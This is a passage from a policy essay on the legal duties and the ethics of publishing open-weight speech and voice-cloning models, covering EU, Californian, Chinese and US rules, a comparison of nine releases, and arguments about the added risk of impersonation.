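There is also an exemption for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Meta could invoke it for Spirit LM, which it licensed for non-commercial research only. But the European Commission warns that the duties apply if someone also puts the system into service for another purpose.

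### The company that builds on a model

When a developer publishes only a model, the duty to mark speech falls on whoever turns it into a system. If a company downloads Moshi, fine-tunes it and offers a telephone assistant in the EU under its own name, that company is the provider. It has to make sure that the assistant identifies itself as an AI and that its speech is marked. The company may use a mark that the model's developer built in, but it is still responsible for showing that the mark is good enough. If the model has no mark, the company has to add one.

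Putting the duty on the company makes sense in one respect, because the company controls the code that runs and can keep a watermark in it. But every company has to do the work separately, and a small one may not know that it has to.

A developer outside the EU can also be a provider, including when people in the EU use its system's output. The Commission says that if a system isn't offered in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there shouldn't be enough to trigger the duties. This exception probably wouldn't help a developer that posts a complete system on a site that anyone in Europe can use.

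### A private copy under EU law

Someone who uses a speech model for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer. The European Commission applies this exclusion even to a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. Other laws, such as those on fraud or privacy, still apply.

The provider of the system that made the deepfake must still mark the output, even if the user has no duty to label it. A recording made with a commercial app therefore carries a hidden mark, but one made with a downloaded model may have neither a mark nor a label, because there may be no provider with a duty to mark it.

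The personal exclusion does not cover habitual scammers, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. A criminal who clones voices for a living is therefore legally required to disclose each deepfake, but this requirement does nothing to stop the fraud, which criminal law already forbids.

Sites that only host recordings made by others aren't deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and they may have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. This guidance covers sites that host recordings, so it doesn't settle the position of sites that host weights.

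### How good does the mark have to be?

Article 50 requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Robust marking has to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperable marking works with other companies' tools, so people don't need a different detector for each model.

The Commission takes cost into account and doesn't expect providers to use techniques that are still experimental. AudioSeal's mark disappears after one pass through Moshi's codec, so it would be hard to call it robust against that codec. Redwing survives much better, but it is so new that a provider could reasonably argue that it isn't yet established practice. That argument will eventually fail, because providers have to update their methods as the technology improves.

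The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general requirements into specific measures. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts, and the final version came out on June 10, 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, so signing and following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the marking duty.

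For audio, signatories commit to two layers of marking. The first is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the sound, which states that AI generated or altered the recording. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed this information. The second is an inaudible watermark in the sound itself, which can remain when someone saves the recording in a format that doesn't keep the metadata.

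Signing the metadata requires a private key, and a developer cannot keep that key private in a published model, just as they cannot keep Redwing's secret key private. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt such situations, including local deployment, from their key-security requirement, but only for the keys used for signed metadata.

Under the code, logging or fingerprinting the output is optional and isn't enough on its own. Kyutai's index of audio from its Moshi demo would therefore not satisfy the code unless the audio also carried metadata and a watermark.

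Signatories must also offer a free way to check for their marks, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of a costly detector. The Commission prefers detectors that people can run on their own devices. AudioSeal fits this preference better than Redwing does, because AudioSeal's detector is public while Redwing's needs the secret key. Bontcheva and colleagues also accept an online service, which would let the provider keep its key secret.

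The code requires very little of developers that publish weights. Signatories normally have to forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems and models they only have to say in the documentation that users should leave the marks in place. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but do not require developers to build watermarks into their models, and they accept that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance.

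### Who enforces Article 50?

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach. A company that hasn't signed the code must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Like a licence, these powers work much better against a business with a known address than against an anonymous uploader.

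### When is a speech model general-purpose?

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. They have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives two main criteria for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

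A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as follows:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The seven-billion-weight Llama 2, on which Meta built Spirit LM, learned from about 2 trillion tokens. The speech training added roughly 100 billion more. The calculation has two steps:

- text training: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²
- speech training: 6 × 7 billion × 100 billion = 0.42 × 10²²

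Spirit LM's total is about 8.8 × 10²², or 88% of the threshold, and nearly all of that computing went into the text model. The same model would have exceeded the threshold if trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The threshold is only indicative, and a model below it can still qualify as a general-purpose AI model if it is general enough, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models that took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. Spirit LM would fit near the bottom of that range.

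Newer models are usually far above the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a version with seven billion weights needed about 7.6 × 10²³ operations before anyone added speech. But exceeding the threshold isn't enough, because the model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission gives a weather-forecasting model as an example of one that probably doesn't qualify as general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that only reads text aloud probably wouldn't qualify, even if its developer built it on a large text model.

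A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model doesn't automatically take over these duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Spirit LM's speech training used 5% of the computing power that went into the text model it was built on. Meta made both models, but another company could do the same amount of speech training on someone else's text model and stay well below the limit.

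Developers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Spirit LM's licence probably wouldn't qualify, because it forbids commercial use and the AI Act's idea of open source includes the freedom to use a model. Developers don't have to mark a model's speech just because the model is general-purpose. However, marking may be among the safety measures required for a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which is more than a hundred times Spirit LM's total.

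### California's duty to revoke a licence

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers any developer whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The legislature passed it in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date to August 2, 2026.

A covered developer must put a hidden disclosure in the audio, images and video that its system generates. As far as is feasible, the disclosure must identify the developer, the system and the time, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The developer must also provide a free detection tool. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

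The Act also requires a covered developer that licenses its system to others to include a contract term making licensees preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

This goes further than the AI Act because it requires the developer to act against users who remove the marks. It also conflicts with permissive licences. The MIT licence doesn't require users to preserve a disclosure function, and it has no clause allowing the developer to terminate the licence. A covered developer that published a speech model under the standard MIT terms would struggle to meet either requirement.

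The 96 hours begin only when the developer discovers what the licensee did, which makes the requirement weak for private copies. The developer could learn of a public product without marks, but almost certainly wouldn't learn of a copy that someone runs at home.

Many developers of open speech models may be too small for the Act to cover. Kyutai TTS 1.6B, for example, has well under a million monthly downloads. But downloads don't measure users, because one download can serve thousands of people through an app, and nobody can count the users of private copies.

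### California's rule for sites that host models

Under AB 853, a site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't put the required disclosures in its output. This rule, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies more directly to publishing weights than the others covered here.

Its effect depends on whose systems it covers. A strict reading could force Hugging Face to stop offering Californians any speech model that generates unmarked audio. Under a narrower reading, it applies only when the developer has a duty to add disclosures, which would leave out most small developers and research groups. The wording gives some support to both readings.

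The word "knowingly" protects a site that doesn't know what a model does. It would give less protection to a site hosting Kyutai TTS 1.6B, because Kyutai says on the model's page that it doesn't add watermarks. A strict reading could therefore penalize openness, since the site would face less legal risk if the developer didn't mention the missing watermark.

The rule regulates only what the site offers. A site could comply by offering a system with a marking step, even if users then delete that step. The rule does not cover copies downloaded before 2027.

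### China's labelling rules

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the rules in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard.

A company that offers generation services to the public in China must put hidden information in a file's metadata. If the content could confuse people, the company must also add a noticeable label. For speech, this can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound pattern at the start, middle or end. If a user asks for a recording without the noticeable label, the company may provide it, but must explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

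Platforms that distribute content have to look for the hidden information and warn the public when they find it. If there is none but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be synthetic. This partly compensates for missing marks, at least for recordings posted on large Chinese platforms. People who post synthetic content also have to declare it.

Under China's labelling rules, a developer that only publishes weights and offers no service to the Chinese public probably has no duty to label. But the rules forbid any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, so in principle they apply to someone with a private copy of the weights who strips a label from a recording. An authority would first have to find that person.

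### Cloned voices in American phone calls

US federal law regulates people who make calls with AI-generated voices. On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one in an automated call. The Federal Trade Commission also forbids people from posing as a business or government agency, with or without AI.

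Neither rule depends on which model made the voice, so both cover a caller with a private copy of an open model. To enforce them, the authorities have to trace the call, as they did with the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind those calls, $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried them, agreed to pay $1 million.

These penalties were for misleading caller-ID information and for failing to check it properly. They show that investigators can find the person behind a cloned voice through the telephone network, but they didn't test the FCC's ruling on AI voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

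### What Hugging Face and GitHub allow

Hosting sites set their own rules, which can be stricter than the law. Hugging Face's content policy forbids fraudulent and intentionally deceptive material and emphasises the consent of people who appear in content, but it doesn't ban voice cloning itself. GitHub's policy forbids projects that are designed for, or promote, using synthetic media to create sexual images without consent or to spread disinformation.

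Both policies focus on a project's apparent purpose, which makes sense for tools with many uses. The sites could easily remove a page that offers a politician's voice for fake campaign messages, but a general model that can clone anyone's voice is harder to classify, because an audiobook producer and a scammer can download the same files. Many copies of VibeVoice stayed on both sites after Microsoft withdrew its code, which suggests that neither site treats such a model as a violation in itself.

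Hugging Face also lets developers put an access gate on a model, as Meta did with Llama 2. Besides collecting contact details, the developer can approve each request by hand. The gate is optional, and it doesn't stop anyone with access from posting the files elsewhere.

Hugging Face has removed access to a model because of how people might use it. In 2022, a developer published GPT-4chan, a text model trained on posts from a message board known for racist abuse. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere. GitHub, by contrast, removed the LLaMA download program in response to a copyright notice.

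In October 2025, Hugging Face staff demonstrated a consent gate for voice cloning. The speaker must read aloud a newly generated sentence that gives permission, and the program clones the voice only if the recording matches the sentence. This would stop someone from using a clip taken from social media, as long as whoever runs the program keeps the check. Hugging Face doesn't require developers to include a consent gate in the models they upload.

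## What do developers of speech models do in practice, and is publishing justified?

The law leaves developers a lot of choice about what to publish, and the table shows what they chose in nine releases. "None stated" means the developer's card or technical report mentions nothing of the kind, and "unconfirmed" means the evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Model | Licence | Can users clone a voice from a recording? | Watermark | Developer's own safety tests | Access gate |
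|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM (2024) | Non-commercial research | No, four voices | None stated | Offensive language | Request form |
| Moshi (2024) | CC BY | No, tuned to one voice | None stated | Offensive language, memorised audio, keeping to its voice | None |
| Chatterbox (2025) | MIT | Yes | Yes, from a separate program | Unconfirmed | None |
| VibeVoice-TTS (2025) | MIT | Yes | Claimed | None stated | None |
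| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | Apache 2.0 | No, preset voices | None stated | None stated | None |
| Qwen3-TTS (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | None stated | None stated | None |
| Voxtral TTS (2026) | CC BY-NC | No, 20 preset voices | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| ZONOS3-Mini (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Phonon 31m (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Built-in voices, with conditions on cloning | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

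These nine aren't a random sample, so the counts below describe them and not the whole field.

Two of the newest models are Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* and Phonon, which comes from Gradium, a Paris company that grew out of Kyutai. *ZONOS3-Mini* has 0.9 billion weights and covers 43 languages, and its sample code clones a speaker from a clip of 5 to 10 seconds. According to Gradium's *Phonon Reaches 1.00% WER on Seed-TTS in May 2026* (2026), the company published Phonon's weights in October 2026, with the 31-million-weight English model under Apache 2.0 and a 40-million-weight version for non-commercial use only.

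It is less clear whether people can clone voices with the published Phonon models. Gradium (2026) says that a larger version, with about 100 million weights, clones a voice from a 10-second sample on an ordinary processor. Le Fil IA's *Gradium publie en open source Phonon, un modèle de synthèse vocale* (2026) lists 37 built-in voices for the 31-million-weight model, but AI agents wrote that summary and nobody read it before publication. In *Phonon*, Dario C. (2026) warns developers that cloning is subject to conditions.

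### What is common and what is rare

Seven of the nine models have permissive licences, including all four that definitely clone a voice from a recording. The two models with non-commercial licences can't do this as supplied. So these developers haven't used strict licences to make up for risky abilities.

Where licences do have limits, the limits often protect the developer's income. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Fish Audio lets companies use its Drama 3 model commercially for free only while their revenue is under $500,000 a year, and that anyone who runs it as a hosted voice service needs a separate licence. These terms depend on a company's revenue, so they do nothing in particular to stop impersonation.

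Published safety tests are rare. The only two models in the table with confirmed tests, Spirit LM and Moshi, are also the oldest. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six groups of speech-generation experiments at Alibaba, none of which concerns misuse. They measured cloning of unseen voices, performance across languages, transfer of a voice between languages, how well the output matched style instructions, adaptation to a chosen speaker, and generation of recordings longer than ten minutes.

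Hu and colleagues at Alibaba tuned Qwen3-TTS on human preferences to improve its speech, whereas chatbot developers also use this technique to teach refusals. The developer of a model that reads text aloud may think that refusals belong in the program that supplies the text, but could still test whether the model repeats recordings from its training data or whether existing detectors recognise its speech.

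Developers also say little about the people whose voices they trained on. Hu and colleagues used more than five million hours of speech but don't name the sources. Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi* describes seven million hours of "readily available audio content" but doesn't state whether the speakers agreed.

The Moshi card is otherwise more candid than most. Kyutai rules out impersonation as a use, says it trained the model on one voice to prevent this, and acknowledges that Moshi's toxicity is only average among existing models. It adds that the model's social limitations will take time to establish. Readers can compare these statements with the tests in the Moshi paper, but they can't do the same for VibeVoice because Microsoft listed its safeguards without publishing tests of them.

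No developer in the table is known to have tested whether its safeguards withstand retraining. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* calls this the test that matters for any open-weight release. Outsiders have already started retraining Qwen3-Omni. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) is about recreating the speech tokens for the component that produces the model's voice, using Kyutai's public codec Mimi, and it cites a public program for fine-tuning that component. A limit to preset voices may therefore depend on how well outsiders can retrain that component.

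### Models that developers kept back

Before 2025, several large companies did not publish their best voice-cloning models. In January 2023, Microsoft announced VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft described the risk of impersonation and didn't release the model. That June, Meta presented Voicebox, which needed a two-second recording, and withheld the model and code because of possible misuse.

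Both companies still published papers that explained their methods, and independent programmers used the VALL-E paper to write their own versions the same year. Because the weights were withheld, the programmers had to train these versions themselves, which took time and money.

OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech. In March 2024 it described a small trial with selected partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored use.

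By September 2026, Google was offering a similar ability to developers in general through Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which is available only as a service. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a customer supplies a 30-second sample and a recording in which the voice's owner gives consent. Google checks that the two voices match before it creates the clone. It watermarks every clip and attaches signed metadata to cloned voices.

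This check prevents a customer from cloning a celebrity's voice just by uploading a clip. However, someone might use an open cloning model to fake the recording of consent. A system that only compared the two voices would accept a good enough fake, so Google would also have to detect synthetic speech. Published cloning models can therefore make hosted ones harder to protect.

Mistral has moved from publishing weights towards offering a service. Its Voxtral 3 family came out in October 2026, and Bartlett notes that it was the first Voxtral release with nothing to download from Hugging Face. kv.by's *Mistral AI представила Voxtral 3* reports that organisations can also run the models on their own machines. If so, Mistral presumably gives the weights to customers under contract rather than publishing them.

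A company like Mistral may have commercial reasons to withhold a model, so withholding doesn't show that a developer is worried about misuse. The safety benefit may be the same either way, but a company with commercial motives might publish as soon as the model stopped making money.

### Written guidance on releases

Staged release is the oldest formal alternative to publishing everything at once. OpenAI used it for the text model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watching for misuse between releases. Staged release works only if the developer learns something at each stage and is prepared to withhold the remaining versions.

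A developer of a speech model could start with a hosted service, then publish weights with preset voices, and release the encoder last, if at all. According to Hu and colleagues, some models in Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS family clone voices, while others only use preset voices or create new ones from a written description. Alibaba could have published the models that don't clone voices first, but it released the whole family.

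The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, charities and universities, published two voluntary sets of recommendations in 2023. One is a framework for synthetic media that covers audio directly, under which those who build, use and distribute the technology should obtain consent and disclose artificial content. The other is guidance on deploying foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), including those that generate audio. It recommends starting with staged release and restricted access for the most capable models.

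In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the US government's main report on open weights. According to *MAIAM*, the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

The NTIA's report covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public safety. That leaves out nearly every model in this comparison; the largest Qwen3-TTS, for example, has 1.7 billion weights. Fish Audio's Drama 3, with 35 billion, is big enough, but it would also have to pose such a threat. The NTIA therefore did not conclude that small voice-cloning models are safe to publish.

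In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open-weight models. It treats malicious audio deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts deciding whether evidence is genuine, and it doesn't set conditions for releasing a speech model.

More recent proposals don't focus on speech either. *MAIAM* would sort models into three tiers, from open educational models to powerful ones available only to approved organisations. Each model would go into the highest tier indicated by any of its capability, its autonomy, the field it affects, or its purpose and safety record. A small voice cloner would score low on capability and autonomy, although impersonation requires neither. *MAIAM* counts mass communication as a high-consequence field, which might put the cloner in a higher tier, but the proposal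 doesn't address voice cloning.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists safety evaluations, red-teaming and staged deployment as norms for releasing models, but most of the speech releases above provide no evidence that their developers followed them. The EU's code of practice covers the marking of audio, but not whether to release a model.

### Habits and norms

A habit is something developers usually do, while a norm is something they believe they ought to do. A developer who departs from a norm can expect criticism and will usually explain why.

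Developers seem to publish speech models under permissive licences out of habit. Nobody expects Mistral to apologise for choosing a non-commercial licence, even if some users are disappointed. Publishing without safety tests also seems to be a habit, and developers show little sign of feeling they have to justify it.

The rule against cloning someone's voice without consent is much closer to a norm. Google checks for consent, OpenAI required it from partners, Meta's research licence forbids impersonation without it, and Microsoft asked for it in VibeVoice's model card. When Microsoft found uses it had ruled out, it withdrew code and published an explanation. But this rule applies to users, and most developers of open cloning models leave them to follow it on their own.

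In 2023 there may also have been a norm, at least among large companies, against publishing models that clone voices well. Microsoft and Meta both withheld theirs and gave similar reasons. If there was such a norm, it didn't last. Hu and colleagues present three-second cloning as an achievement and say that Alibaba released the models to help research and development. They don't explain why it was now acceptable to publish an ability that Microsoft had considered too risky three years earlier.

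### What people gain from published weights

The argument for publication has several premises, and some support publishing a speech model without supporting voice cloning.

Research access is one of the stronger arguments for publishing weights. The technical report for Qwen3-TTS contains little about how the model fails, but anyone with the weights can investigate. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other voice-cloning models on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The study found that Qwen3-TTS was the most intelligible but reproduced rhythm and intonation less well than the others. One of its two cloning methods became much worse when the transcript of a short voice sample contained errors.

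Baroudi and colleagues also found that automatic measures ranked the models differently from human listeners, so a high similarity score in a developer's report doesn't prove that a cloned voice will fool people. Outsiders could have run some of these tests through a hosted service, but researchers need the weights to suppress part of a model's internal activity or to retrain it and see whether its refusals survive.

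A developer could share the weights only with approved researchers instead of publishing them. But the first LLaMA leaked after Meta did this, and an approval process can also exclude people without a university or company affiliation.

Privacy is a good reason to publish a model, but a weaker reason to include voice cloning. Preset voices are enough for most private uses, such as having confidential documents read aloud, and even the smallest Phonon model has a choice of voices. People who want to preserve a voice they are losing are an exception, because they need cloning and may not want to send recordings of themselves to a company.

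For neglected languages, the main benefit of publishing weights is that others can retrain the model. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) provides open speech resources and text-to-speech models for languages with little data. Gomes argues more generally that open weights are one of the main ways countries without large data centres can adapt AI to local needs.

Hosted services can cover more languages than open-weight models. Google's service can create voices in more than 100 languages and dialects, compared with ten for Qwen3-TTS and 43 for ZONOS3-Mini. The advantage of open weights is that speakers of a missing language don't have to wait for Google to add it. Withholding the encoder to prevent cloning removes part of this advantage.

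Publishing a model's weights helps people who build detectors of synthetic speech, because they can generate as much of it as they like and try unusual settings. Baroudi and colleagues, for example, included a fake-speech detector in their tests. Developers can also support this work by releasing speech samples or their own detector instead of the model. A detector trained on one model may not recognise speech from the next, so a new release can also create more work for the people who build detectors.

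### What publication costs

The main argument against publication is that nobody can undo it. Uncertainty about the harm is therefore a reason to wait or release in stages, especially when waiting has few drawbacks.

Each release can also reduce the money and skill that impersonation requires. Cloning a voice with Qwen3-TTS doesn't require a large computer. The smaller version that clones voices takes up 2.5 gigabytes, and Bartlett mentions an unofficial conversion that needs about 1.9 gigabytes, including the codec, and runs without a graphics processor. The programmer Simon Willison tried the cloning through a free demo in his browser, without installing anything.

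Building a model has become easier too. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes a speech-and-text model with about 0.1 billion weights, built by a single independent researcher. It takes in text, speech and images, answers in text or speech, and can imitate a voice. Gong saved work by using existing encoders for sound and images. Kyutai, by comparison, trained Moshi on 1,016 high-end graphics processors.

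MiniMind-O is the weaker of the two models. Its average voice similarity was about 0.60, and roughly 9% of the characters in its speech didn't match the text it was meant to say. Still, it shows how much one person can build from parts others have published.

The size of the resulting harm is uncertain, because the fraud figures don't show how often criminals use a downloaded model.

### "The tools are already available"

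Developers can reply that refusing to publish would achieve little if equally good tools are already available. On this argument, the relevant quantity is the added risk:

added risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

For a single decision to publish, the right comparison is between the model and what people who would misuse it already have. A model capable of serious harm can add almost none if those people already have something just as good.

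The premise needs checking, though, because a hosted service with the same sound quality isn't an equal tool for a criminal if it requires an account, a payment and a consent recording. Hu and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS with commercial systems from MiniMax and ElevenLabs, and the larger version of its faster model had the highest speaker similarity in all ten languages. In English, it scored 0.775, compared with 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. Alibaba ran these tests itself, and didn't use ElevenLabs' newest system. If the results are right, Alibaba gave everyone a model that clones voices more closely than those commercial systems, without their controls.

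Earlier open models are a fairer comparison. On a common English test, the word error rate was 1.83% for F5-TTS, 1.45% for CosyVoice 3 and 1.24% for the best Qwen3-TTS model. This measures only whether the words come out correctly, but the differences are small, and several open models could already clone a voice. When Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, the premise that this capability was already available was probably close to true for an English-speaking scammer.

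Releasing a model may add more risk in languages other than English. If a model is the first to clone voices well in a language, its release could add a lot of risk for that language's speakers, however many English models exist. Those speakers may also benefit the most, because they previously had no good speech model. A developer that adds 30 languages therefore can't assess the added risk from English results alone.

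### One release and many

Even when the premise is true of every single release, it can fail for all of them together. Suppose that making a convincing clone takes ten hours of work, and that each new release cuts the time by a fifth. After eight releases, it takes:

10 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1.7 hours

The eighth developer's release saves an impersonator only about 25 minutes, so the developer can truthfully say that the release made little difference. But together the eight releases save more than eight hours, and many people who wouldn't spend ten hours on a fraud might spend two. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever each developer compares its model only to the previous one.

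In Zyphra's series of releases, each model makes the next look like a modest step. *Beta Release of Zonos-v0.1* presented two open models of 1.6 billion weights and claimed that their quality matched or exceeded that of leading commercial systems. In June 2026, Zyphra published the weights of ZONOS2 and claimed that it cloned voices with extraordinary fidelity. ZONOS3-Mini followed with only 0.9 billion weights. These are Zyphra's own claims about its products, so they are better evidence of the direction of the releases than of the size of each improvement.

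At least one user has noticed the change as well. A blogger who had complained about the quality of open text-to-speech models reports six months later, in *TTS doesn't suck anymore* (duarteocarmo), that good options now exist, and singles out Qwen3-TTS for its full support of cloning. This is one person's impression, but it describes a large change over six months in which many individual releases may have looked minor.

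Publishing the original VALL-E today would probably add very little risk. Microsoft reports a higher similarity score for the published VibeVoice-Realtime than for VALL-E 2 and Voicebox, although users can't supply new voices to VibeVoice-Realtime. That doesn't mean Microsoft was wrong to withhold VALL-E in 2023, because other developers hadn't yet released the tools that make the added risk so small now.

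### Would someone else publish it anyway?

A developer can answer this objection by arguing that another company would soon publish a similar model. If that's true, withholding one model does little more than delay the availability of such models by a few months, even over a long sequence of releases. This argument relies on a prediction about what other developers will do, whereas the claim that similar models are already available can be tested now.

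There is some support for publishing weights. American, Chinese and French companies have all published speech models, and Gong's work suggests that small teams will be able to make better ones. Gomes argues that restricting access without providing a supervised alternative pushes users towards less visible channels. This seems plausible for speech, because someone who can't download a model from Microsoft can download one from Alibaba.

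The prediction isn't certain, however, and developers influence whether it comes true. If each company publishes because it expects the others to, the models appear even if every company would have preferred to wait. Mistral's decision to keep Voxtral 3 off Hugging Face shows that a company can change course. An agreement to withhold easy voice cloning would do more than one company's restraint, but it would have to include developers in several countries, and a single strong release could undermine it.

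Gomes's preferred remedy, safeguards built into computer chips, is poorly suited to speech models. Chips with these safeguards might record or limit large training runs, but a voice cloner that runs on an ordinary processor doesn't need such chips, and existing computers would still work without the safeguards.

On the present evidence, publishing a speech model with preset voices is fairly easy to justify. It offers most of the privacy benefit and much of the research benefit, and anyone who wants to impersonate a particular person must do extra work or use another model. Publishing a model that makes voice cloning easy requires a stronger argument. The developer should be able to show that criminals could already do the same thing in the same languages, with no more skill or oversight, and it should count the effect of its own earlier releases. None of the nine releases is known to have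 come with such an analysis.
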